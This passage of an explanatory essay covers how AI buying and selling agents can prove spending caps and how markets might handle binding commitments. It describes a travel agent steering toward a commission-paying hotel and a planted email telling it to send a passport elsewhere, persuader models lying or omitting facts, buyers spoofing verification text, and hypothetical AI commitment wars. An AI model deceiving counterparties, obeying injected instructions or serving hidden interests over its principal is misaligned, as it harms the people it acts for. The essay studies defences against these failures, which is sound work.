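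A principal can also authorize several agents with the same credential, and one agent can store several mandates and choose which to present. A buyer could hold one mandate for 50 and another for 90, and show the seller only the first. Mandates cannot rule this out because each one grants a permission without excluding others. A mandate for 50 can prove to a payment company that the agent may pay 50, but it cannot prove to the seller that nobody on the buyer's side may pay more than that.

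Most buyers can't yet produce a mandate. *AP2*, a guide from the software vendor Lumar, described adoption in July 2026 as being in early pilots. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that in October the card industry's technical body was still developing a way for the companies handling a payment to see what the consumer had authorized. A missing mandate is therefore not strong evidence of a bluff.

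### Zero-knowledge range proofs

A buyer may want to prove that its limit is low without revealing the figure. Suppose its principal has set a limit of 45. If the buyer shows the seller this number, the seller has good reason to ask for exactly 45. The buyer would do better to prove only that its limit is at most 50, which still rules out a price of 70.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one here, a party that the seller trusts, such as the buyer's bank, first signs a commitment to the limit. A common form is

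C = g^v × h^r

where v is the limit, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public values chosen so that nobody knows how they are related. The seller cannot work out v from C, and the buyer cannot later pretend that C contains a different limit.

The buyer must show that d = 50 − v is not negative. The seller can compute a commitment to d without knowing v, by dividing g^50 by C. The buyer writes d as six binary digits, commits to each digit separately, and proves that every digit is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. It then proves that the digits add up to d when weighted by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the buyer's limit is 45, d is 5, or 000101 in binary, but a limit of 90 would make d −40, which no set of six binary digits could produce.

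Lin and colleagues' *Binding Agent ID* describes similar credentials for identity checks. An institution signs a person's details, and the person can then prove that they are at least 18 without giving their age. The verifier looks up the institution's key in a public registry, which also lists revoked credentials. A buyer could likewise prove that its signed limit has not been revoked. But if the principal can have the limit revoked at will, the seller has learned that the limit is easy to lift.

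The proof also has to establish the claimed limit itself. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes agents that attach a zero-knowledge proof to every offer, showing that the price falls within the sender's private range. Generating each proof takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end device. If a buyer offers 50 with such a proof, the seller learns that the buyer can pay 50, but not whether its limit is 50 or 90.

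Their agents also run a joint calculation before bargaining that reveals only whether the two sides' ranges overlap. If a buyer claims it can pay at most 50, the seller could enter a minimum of 70 and see whether the ranges overlap. This test is useful only if the buyer has to enter a limit that someone else has signed, since otherwise it could enter 50 even if its real limit were higher.

A range proof keeps a signed limit private but does not make it any firmer. The seller still has to trust the bank that signed the limit and the software that checks the proof. The bank could have signed a second limit of 90, and the principal could still send another agent.

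### Attestation of the agent's program

A mandate contains no information about what the buyer's software will do. Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which program is running in a protected part of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. The enclave is meant to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside it.

The buyer loads its program into the enclave, and the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The seller sends a new random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, using a key that the seller can trace to the manufacturer. The seller checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has reviewed. Because the random number is new, the buyer cannot reuse an old signature.

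The hash has to cover the limit itself. If the program reads its instructions from a separate file, the hash may be the same whether that file sets the limit at 50 or 90. Hashing the instructions too is still not enough if a language model decides whether to follow them, since models sometimes break real limits. The seller should look for a few lines of ordinary code that prevent the program from authorizing any payment above 50.

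The seller has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. It also has to trust the hardware to resist attack. Schlegel and Sun cite demonstrated attacks that exploit cache timing, speculative execution (work a processor does in advance) and memory-access patterns. The risk matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party with a reason to attack the enclave may also own the machine.

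The system in *Binding Agent ID* avoids relying on a chip manufacturer in this way. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program with a given fingerprint ran and gave a particular output. Checking the proof takes milliseconds, but producing it generally takes far more computing than running the program, so the method suits a short spending check better than a whole language model.

With either method, the principal can stop the program and start a copy with a limit of 90. The seller knows which program was running when it checked, but not which one will be running an hour later. The program can hold the principal to the limit only if the program controls something the principal cannot take back, such as the money.

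Enclaves also let an agent commit to forgetting. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a buyer values a carpet at $12,000 and a vendor values it at $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000. As in Abreu and Gul's model, each holds out, hoping to pass for an obstinate type. But suppose the buyer visibly takes a pill that makes it keep forgetting how long the talks have lasted. The vendor then gains nothing by holding out, because the buyer can't tell that the vendor has done so. In the equilibrium Schlegel and Sun construct, the vendor accepts $4,000.

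An agent could take the equivalent of this pill by running in an enclave with a program that wipes its memory after every message. The seller would also need to know that the principal is not keeping count and cannot intervene.

### Contracts enforced outside the agent

The parties can control what an agent is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must submit a mathematical proof with every action. The parties first write an agreement in a formal language, including clauses that must hold at all times. The agent then runs inside an "Airlock", a program that controls its access to payments, documents and other tools. Before each action, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that the action respects the contract. It carries out the action only if a small checker verifies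 the proof.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating, and when the agent requests one, the rating is only 5. The agent later reads an email containing a false instruction to send the passport elsewhere, and the Airlock blocks that too. No valid proof exists for either action, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email. Once the agent can prove that the trip and the visa are complete, the Airlock releases a €300 fee without asking the family.

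For the buyer's cap, the contract would limit total spending, including fees, to 50. If the seller persuades the agent to pay 51, the agent cannot prove that the total is at most 50, so the payment does not go through. This protects the cap against a confused or manipulated agent much better than a line in a prompt. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a hostile one, provided certain assumptions about the system are true.

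Those assumptions mean that the seller has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the attestation that this software is running. The tool descriptions also have to be accurate. If a payment tool's description omits a fee, for instance, the agent could prove that it was within a budget it had actually exceeded.

The contract binds the agent, but a principal that signs it only with its own agent might be free to cancel it and sign another. Adding the seller as a party doesn't solve the problem if the principal and the seller can cancel by agreement, because after an impasse both would gain from canceling and trading at 60. The cap binds only if it lasts until a deadline and nobody who would profit from lifting it can do so earlier.

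| Evidence for the cap of 50 | Authentic? | Current? | Can the principal replace it? | Can the principal use another agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Yes | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Yes | Yes |
| Range proof of a signed limit | Yes, with the figure hidden | As current as the signed limit | Yes | Yes |
| Attested program | Yes | At the moment of the check | Yes, by starting another program | Yes |
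| Contract enforced outside the agent | Yes | Until the contract ends | Not if the contract rules out early changes | Yes |

None of these methods shows that the principal has no other agent or bank account. A contract could discourage a second purchase by holding a deposit, which the principal would lose if any of its agents bought the item for more than 50. In the running example, a deposit of 50 would leave the principal worse off buying at any price above 50 than not buying at all. But somebody would have to link each agent to its principal, perhaps through a registry like the one in *Binding Agent ID*.

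### Proving a cap that nobody needed

Even perfect evidence of a cap doesn't show why the principal set it. A principal willing to pay 100 can put 50 in an Airlock, rule out any change before Friday, and show the seller the contract, and every check will pass. If the principal has no other way to buy, the seller must choose between gaining 10 and gaining nothing, just as if the buyer had only 50 to spend.

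In the earlier market of 455 buyers, sellers gained an average of 23.1 per buyer. If every uncapped buyer could impose a binding cap of 50 at no cost, every claim of a cap would be true, but sellers would gain only 10 per buyer. A market has reason to restrict such commitments because they can harm sellers, but a seller that meets one during a negotiation may have little choice except to accept.

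The seller can look for signs that the cap was set for a reason other than bargaining. A spending limit that the buyer published last year for all purchases of this kind is less likely to be a tactic than one it signed this morning for this item. An early date alone isn't enough, since a principal could sign caps of 30, 50 and 70 in advance and show each seller the one that helps most in that negotiation.

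### How well agents use proof

An agent also has to respond sensibly to evidence. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) provides the most direct test so far, though it concerns secrecy rather than price. It builds on a proposal for what Stephenson and colleagues call NDAI agreements. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but an investor who has heard the description may use it without paying. In an NDAI agreement, both sides send agents into an enclave. If the agents reach a deal, the program releases the agreed terms, and if they don't, it deletes everything. The inventor's agent can then safely describe the idea in full, as long as it knows that the enclave is genuine.

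Bottazzi and Park had first tried the idea in the board game *Diplomacy*, expecting players who could negotiate in a protected zone to form more alliances. Language models instead formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspected that the models didn't recognize when they were protected, and tested this separately.

They gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and had each reply to a buyer that asked for technical details. In one version of the prompt, they told the agent that it was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak. In the other three, they told it that it was in an enclave. Two of those three also told the agent to call a verification tool, which reported in one version that the enclave had passed and in the other that it had failed. They used ten inventions and ran each combination of model, prompt and invention five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another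 model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| Model | Told it is not secure | Told it is secure | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
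| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, an unproven claim of security raised disclosure from 0.303 to 0.445, and a passing check raised it only slightly more, to 0.468. A failing check cut disclosure to 0.091, well below its level when the prompt said outright that the environment was insecure. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

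The averages understate how well most of the models used a passing check. Seven of the ten disclosed more after a passing check than after the bare claim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed less, which pulled the average down. Without those two, average disclosure would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54.

Besides providing evidence, the passing check adds a tool and an instruction to use it, neither of which accompanies the bare claim. At least half of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies after a passing check revealed nothing, so the extra step may have disrupted these two models. The prompts with passing and failing checks differed only in the tool's answer, and every model disclosed more when the check passed, so the models did respond to the result. The worrying finding for a negotiator is how much some of them also disclosed in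 response to a bare claim.

Disclosure is an imperfect measure of what a model believes. An agent may accept that it is in an enclave and still withhold details as a bargaining tactic, especially since it was instructed to weigh progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks. GPT-5.2 revealed more than half of the details even after being told that the environment was insecure. The experiment also covered only a single reply rather than a whole negotiation, and both the enclave and the tool's reports were simulated. Nobody has run the equivalent test with a claimed price cap, so it isn't known whether models that trust an unproven claim of security would also trust an unproven claim of a locked budget.

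### Choosing what to check

In practice, a seller can verify only some of what a buyer says. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this situation with five models. One agent described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. Each case had 12 or 24 features. The second agent could check half of them, up to a maximum of eight, but each check reduced its payoff. It then estimated all the features. The first agent's goal was to make some of the estimates too favorable, and it was penalized if a check exposed a lie.

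Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging others' claims. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the best persuaders but ranked fourth of the five as a judge, while Gemini 3 Flash showed the reverse pattern. A model that bargains persuasively may therefore still be easy to fool.

Checking everything did not work well either. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were about as accurate as the other models', but it spent more than twice as much on checks as most of them and earned by far the lowest score. The researchers later told another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which kinds of claim the most successful judges had checked and how much they had spent. In the cases with 24 features, this cut its spending on checks by about 19% and raised its overall score by 6%.

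Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the judge (GPT-5-mini) could verify of the persuader's (Grok 4.1 Fast's) claims. When the judge could verify nothing, the persuader invented and exaggerated much more. When every stated fact came with the truth attached, the persuader mostly stopped inventing and instead left out whatever was unfavorable, and the judge's estimates were most accurate. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but one would expect the same shift from lying to omission in a buyer with several mandates, which would show the one for 50 and not mention the one for 90.

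A seller should therefore decide what evidence it needs instead of waiting to see what the buyer provides. It could ask the buyer to state in writing that its principal has authorized no other agent to buy the item. The seller can't verify this during the talks, but a false statement would be easier to penalize later than an omission.

### Checking proofs in ordinary code

A language model should not decide whether a proof is valid. Questions such as whether a signature matches a key or whether a mandate expired at noon have definite answers, which ordinary software can check. The AP2 specification requires mandate checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, even when a language model handles a company's messages. Similarly, with proof-carrying contracts, the agent may use any model to find a proof but cannot influence the checker.

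The seller's software should verify the signature, confirm that the signer is on an approved list, and check that the record applies to this purchase and has not expired or been revoked. It should also look up whether the principal can change the limit. The seller can write the rules for each type of evidence in advance. The result of these checks then determines which replies the model may choose from.

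| Result of the check | What the seller's agent may do |
|---|---|
| No proof, or a proof that fails | Treat the cap as an unproven claim |
| Valid cap, but the principal can raise it or pay another way | Ask the principal to approve 70, and weigh the chance that it will |
| Valid cap that nobody can lift or avoid before the deadline | Accept 50, unless another sale is worth more than 10 |

A failed check should not count as proof of a lie, because certificates expire and servers go down. An agent that reacts as sharply as the models in Bottazzi and Park's experiment could lose honest buyers because of a technical fault.

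The model also needs to receive the result through a channel that the buyer cannot write to. In the experiment, the model received a passing check as a few lines of text stating that the attestation was valid. A buyer's agent could type the same lines into its own message, and the model might not tell the two apart. The seller's software can prevent this by enforcing the table in code, so that the model cannot accept 50 on the basis of a cap unless the software has recorded a valid proof of it.

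## Deciding which commitments a market should admit

Buyers that can prove that a self-imposed constraint is binding can bargain hard without bluffing, and sellers can use the same technology. A market operator therefore has to decide which commitments to recognize and what happens when two of them conflict.

### When both sides can bind themselves

Suppose each side can provably bind itself to take at least 50 of the 60, and must decide whether to do so before seeing the other's choice. A bound buyer pays at most 50, and a bound seller accepts at least 90.

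| | Seller binds | Seller does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer binds | No sale | Buyer 50, seller 10 |
| Buyer does not bind | Buyer 10, seller 50 | 30 each |

Each side does better to bind if the other won't, and better not to if the other will. If the other side binds with probability q, the two choices are equally good when

50(1 − q) = 10q + 30(1 − q), which means q = 2/3

In the symmetric equilibrium, each side binds with probability 2/3. Both bind in 4/9 of negotiations, and those sales fail. Each side expects to gain 16.7, compared with 30 if nobody could bind. Crawford traced impasse to uncertainty about the cost of backing down, but here both sides know everything except each other's choice.

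The game also has equilibria in which one side always binds and the other never does. If buyers always bind, every sale goes through at 50. A market could settle into this custom, which wastes none of the surplus but leaves sellers with a sixth of it.

The damage depends on how much a lock can claim.

| Share that each side can lock in | Chance that each side binds | Sales that fail | Each side's expected gain |
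|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17% | 3% | 29.2 |
| 40 | 33% | 11% | 26.7 |
| 50 | 67% | 44% | 16.7 |
| 55 | 83% | 69% | 9.2 |

An operator that allowed only modest locks would lose few sales, but it would need to know the surplus to tell which locks are modest. A buyer who values the good at 100 and is locked at a price of 65 gets a surplus of 35. That is 35 of a total of 60 if the seller's cost is 40, but 35 of 40 if the seller's cost is 60.

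### The race to commit first

Suppose instead that the market publishes each commitment immediately. The side that commits first gets 50, and the other sees the commitment and settles for 10. No sale fails, but being first is worth 40 more than being second. If both sides can pay for speed, the standard model of such contests predicts that two evenly matched rivals will spend a total of 40 on average. That leaves each with an average of 10, which is less than they expected when they chose without seeing each other's commitments.

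A party can also get ahead by committing before it knows much. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. Each benefits from committing sooner, even though they would all be better off if they all thought longer first.

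In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, they go to all-out war. A buying agent and a selling agent with different formulas for a fair price could fail to agree on a sale for a similar reason.

Kokotajlo is mainly worried about systems far more powerful than a purchasing agent, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. But Kokotajlo expects more drastic commitments from AI than from people partly because a change to an AI's code is enough to commit it, and that is true of any software.

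One possible answer is for agents to sometimes refuse greedy demands. A seller that considers 30 each fair could accept a locked demand for 50 slightly less than 60% of the time. The buyer would then average slightly less than 30, so it would gain nothing by binding itself. If it did so anyway, more than half of the sales would still go through. A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, expects smart agents to solve the problem in roughly this way. DiGiovanni objects that the buyer may have committed earlier, when it expected to meet sellers with a different policy. This objection is weaker in a market where thousands of sellers run the same software and buyers can learn its policy in advance.

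Others have also found the problem hard to dismiss. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but calls some common arguments for this overconfident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about superintelligent AI, now opens with a note that its argument may have a fatal flaw. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) suggests that agents reevaluate a commitment when they learn of a possibility they had not conceived of. That would help an agent that committed too early, though a counterparty could abuse the exception by inventing new possibilities.

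An operator could make every commitment tentative for a minute before it takes effect. If the buyer commits at noon and the seller commits two seconds later, both see the conflict before either commitment takes effect, and the seller can withdraw. This would prevent many impasses, but the two would still race to commit first, because the buyer gets 50 for being two seconds faster.

### Sealed offers

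An operator can also run the sale so that neither side can make claims. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes a rule under which the buyer and seller each submit one sealed price. In the version that later became standard, they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own. In one equilibrium, they submit

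seller's price = 2/3 × cost + 25

buyer's price = 2/3 × valuation + 8⅓

A seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7, and a buyer with a valuation of 100 offers 75, so they trade at 63.3. A buyer with a valuation of 60 would offer only 48.3, and the sale would fail even though it would create a gain of 20. In general, they trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25.

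This prevents 44% of the sales that would have benefited both sides, about the same share as fail when each side can lock in 50. But the sales it prevents are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains. Averaged over all pairs, including those with nothing to gain from trading, the rule yields 14.1 out of a possible 16.7, or 84%, compared with 56% for the market with locks.

No other rule could do better in this example. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when the ranges of possible costs and valuations overlap, no bargaining rule can produce every beneficial sale. The proof assumes that valuations vary continuously, either side can refuse to take part, and nobody subsidizes the trade.

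Their result covers negotiations with any amount of talk. A trusted computer could ask each side for its valuation and then carry out that side's equilibrium strategy, including any bluffs. If a party could gain by lying to the computer, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original negotiation, which an equilibrium rules out. So it is enough to study rules under which neither side can gain by lying.

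One such rule charges the buyer the seller's stated cost and pays the seller the buyer's stated valuation. Neither side can improve its own price by lying. But each side receives the entire surplus, so someone else has to contribute an amount equal to that surplus. In the example, the smallest subsidy that would make every beneficial sale happen is 16.7 per pair, which equals the entire gain from trade.

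The limit has exceptions. For instance, Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that fully efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. A proven cap is not an exception, because it isn't evidence of a valuation.

Sealed offers can also work much worse than in the example. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best achievable result to no gains. People seem to avoid the bad ones, since subjects in the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* captured a large portion of the gains and behaved roughly as the two formulas above predict. A developer could program such a formula into an agent, though the agent would need a reasonable estimate of the range of prices.

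A posted price is simpler still. If the operator in the example set a price of 50 and let each side accept or refuse, the two sides would realize 75% of the possible gain, and neither would have a reason to misstate its valuation. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation.

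Sealed offers keep locks out only if the two sides cannot communicate beforehand. A buyer that could first show the seller a program that never pays more than 50 would regain its advantage. The operator also has to rule out a second round, since agents that expect one will treat their first offers as opening positions. An honest buyer with a real cap of 50 does fairly well under this rule, because it can submit a price of 50 or less without having to convince anyone that the cap exists.

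### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Some commitments make cooperation easier, so an operator has reason not to ban them all. Suppose each side in the running example gives the operator a program that reads the other side's program. It binds its own side to 50 unless the two programs are identical. When both sides submit this program, neither is bound and each gets 30. If only one side switched to a program that always binds, that side would get nothing, and if it switched to one that never binds, it would get 10. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described this kind of arrangement in 2004 and called it a program equilibrium.

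*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a more general result. In two-player games, voluntary conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the running example, these outcomes include the even split, but also every other division from 50–10 to 10–50.

Comparing programs word for word is also fragile. If two developers wrote the same rule in different words, both agents would bind themselves and lose the sale.

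*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require agents to reveal their programs. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds the agents only if all of them commit. Otherwise, they all act freely.

Simple reinforcement-learning agents trained this way learned to propose and accept cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. Agents trained independently betrayed each other. The cooperating agents still refused to commit when their partner proposed betrayal. In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and the agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several steps at a time.

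These agents were much simpler than language models and were tested on the games they had practiced, so the results are weak evidence of how well a negotiating agent would use the procedure. But the procedure has an advantage for a market, because it never binds one party alone. If a lock takes effect only with the seller's consent, the buyer cannot use it to force a price of 50.

### Making a clash less costly

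A market that cannot prevent conflicting locks may still be able to reduce the damage with a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Unlike a rule for splitting the surplus, it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

Suppose the buyer is locked at 50 and the seller at 90. They could agree in advance that, if this happens, the buyer will pay 90, the seller will receive 50, and the remaining 40 will go to charity. Each side would gain 10, the same as if it had given in, and neither would have to reveal its reservation price. DiGiovanni's agenda cites a 2024 result that similarly guarantees that no party does worse than if it had fully conceded.

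If both sides still bound themselves two-thirds of the time, the charity rule would raise each side's expected gain from 16.7 to 21.1. But the rule also makes binding more attractive. If the other side has bound itself, a party now gains 10 whether or not it binds itself too. If the other side hasn't, the party still gains 50 by binding and 30 by not binding. Both sides could then end up always binding and gaining 10 each, less than the 16.7 they would expect without the rule.

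DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, in which insurance encourages people to take risks. A party that foresees the problem will join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and how to guarantee this is still an open question.

The parties also have to keep their promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check only afterwards, by observing what the parties did. A court or a reputation system could enforce these promises without inspecting anyone's instructions. They can rule out certain actions, tie the parties' actions to the result of a separate "token" game, or depend on what each party would have done by default.

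In their main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

In the token game, each country writes down its choice, and both have promised to carry out whatever a prearranged table assigns to that pair of choices. The table converts a payoff of v into 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last of these, which doesn't fit its formula but is still better than −10.) Since the new game has the same structure as the old one, the countries should make the same choices in it, and neither ends up worse off whatever those choices are.

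The extra gains come from outcomes that the countries would not have reached by themselves. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. If a lottery decides which country sends its navy, and one country wins two times in three, that country gets 5 on average and the other gets 2. The countries can run the lottery with a cryptographic coin flip that both can check.

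A token game like this cannot help in the running example. The 50–10 and 30–30 splits already use the whole surplus, so the table would have to leave them unchanged. A formula that does so also leaves the double lock at zero. The parties would need another source of gain, such as a delivery date that suits both better.

Promises based on default behavior can achieve more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if all parties can credibly reveal what they would have done, a safe improvement exists whenever rational players might reach a wasteful outcome, such as a double lock. But this again requires proof, because each side has to show that it would have bound itself.

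Finding a suitable set of promises can also be difficult. Deciding whether the parties could all benefit by giving up certain actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. A computer can decide this quickly for token games that allow lotteries. An operator would probably do better to offer one tested rule than to expect agents to find their own during a negotiation.

### Responding to a substitute threat

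Some counterparties threaten to do harm as well as to walk away. For example, a buyer might threaten to spend $100 on ads attacking the seller's business unless it gets a price of 50. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests surrogate goals as a defense against such threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent to draw threats away from what the principal cares about.

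The seller could make its agent care as much about the buyer burning $100 as about the buyer spending $100 on hostile ads. The buyer can then threaten to burn the money and be just as likely to get its way. If the agent refuses and the buyer burns the money, the seller loses nothing. But the buyer has to believe that the agent has this goal. If the agent treats the two threats alike, the buyer also has no particular reason to choose the harmless one, so the seller might make the agent slightly less likely to give in to the threat to run ads.

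Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They tried four methods to get models to give in to both threats equally often. The first explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on examples. The third used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, so the model that responded never saw the original threat. The fourth added fine-tuning to the translation step.

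Fine-tuning matched the two responses most closely, and the three-step method came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 scenarios.

An agent with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire when nobody is threatening it. The researchers tested this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they could not.

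These results favor the three-step method, but the study tested old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which only had to decide whether to give in. A negotiating agent might reply with a counteroffer, which someone would have to translate back into terms that fit the original threat. Many models also gave in to pointless threats, such as a buyer threatening to bake pineapple pizzas, until the researchers instructed them not to. That problem is more basic than the one surrogate goals can fix.

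### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write useful binding agreements. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching color for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player that reached its goal got 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it had left. The study used six models and 80 boards.

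Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves but were free to break those promises. They broke 32% on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. Another model turned their agreement into a structured record, and once both players accepted it, the game carried it out automatically. A player that couldn't pay what it had promised lost all its points. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

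Contracts in ordinary language were less successful. The players' negotiation served as the contract, and a judge model read it before each move to decide whether it applied. The two forms of contract had very different effects on boards where neither player could finish alone.

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Promises and a contract in ordinary language | 46% |
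| Promises and a contract run as code | 79% |

Contracts in ordinary language and contracts that ran as code covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. But players with an ordinary-language contract made half as many further deals. When they declined one, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a code contract. A vague agreement may have made the models overconfident about what they had already secured.

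On boards where only one player needed help, contracts run as code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. But when the players could instead bargain over shares of the points for finishing, the contracts were often very unequal. In 39% of these games, only one player received any points from the other, and the stronger player gained most when it made take-it-or-leave-it offers. Binding contracts can therefore prevent broken promises without making the terms fairer. For most models, the study ran each combination of board and contract only once, and every model played only against itself.

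### Which rule suits which market

The operator of a market with many buyers and sellers of similar goods can mostly ignore locks, because sellers can turn to other buyers. Garratt and Pycia cite several studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. An auction with sealed offers from both sides would suit such a market.

When one buyer faces one seller and price is the only issue, a single round of sealed offers is probably the best choice. The operator could post a price instead if it knows what such items usually cost and are worth. Both rules prevent some sales, but mostly ones that would have benefited the buyer and seller little.

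More complicated deals require agents to discuss terms other than price. The operator of such a market could enforce contracts that both sides have accepted, preferably as code, and refuse to verify locks that one side has imposed alone. Principals could still cap their agents' spending, but the operator would keep the caps private, as AP2 normally does, so that a buyer cannot use its cap to put pressure on a seller. Some buyers with real caps would lose deals as a result. The operator could make an exception for limits that a company registered well in advance and applies to all its purchases of a given kind.

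Conditional commitments and agreed fallbacks take more work to set up, so they make most sense for companies that negotiate with each other regularly and would lose a lot if talks broke down. The companies should agree on the details before they know what they will want to demand, since a fallback can encourage greedier demands.

On the open internet, no operator can enforce any of these rules, so a seller's agent may face a buyer that has proven it is locked at 50. The seller's agent gains 10 by accepting. If it refuses such offers four times in ten, it gains 6 on average, which is worthwhile only if enough buyers learn of the policy and stop locking themselves at 50.
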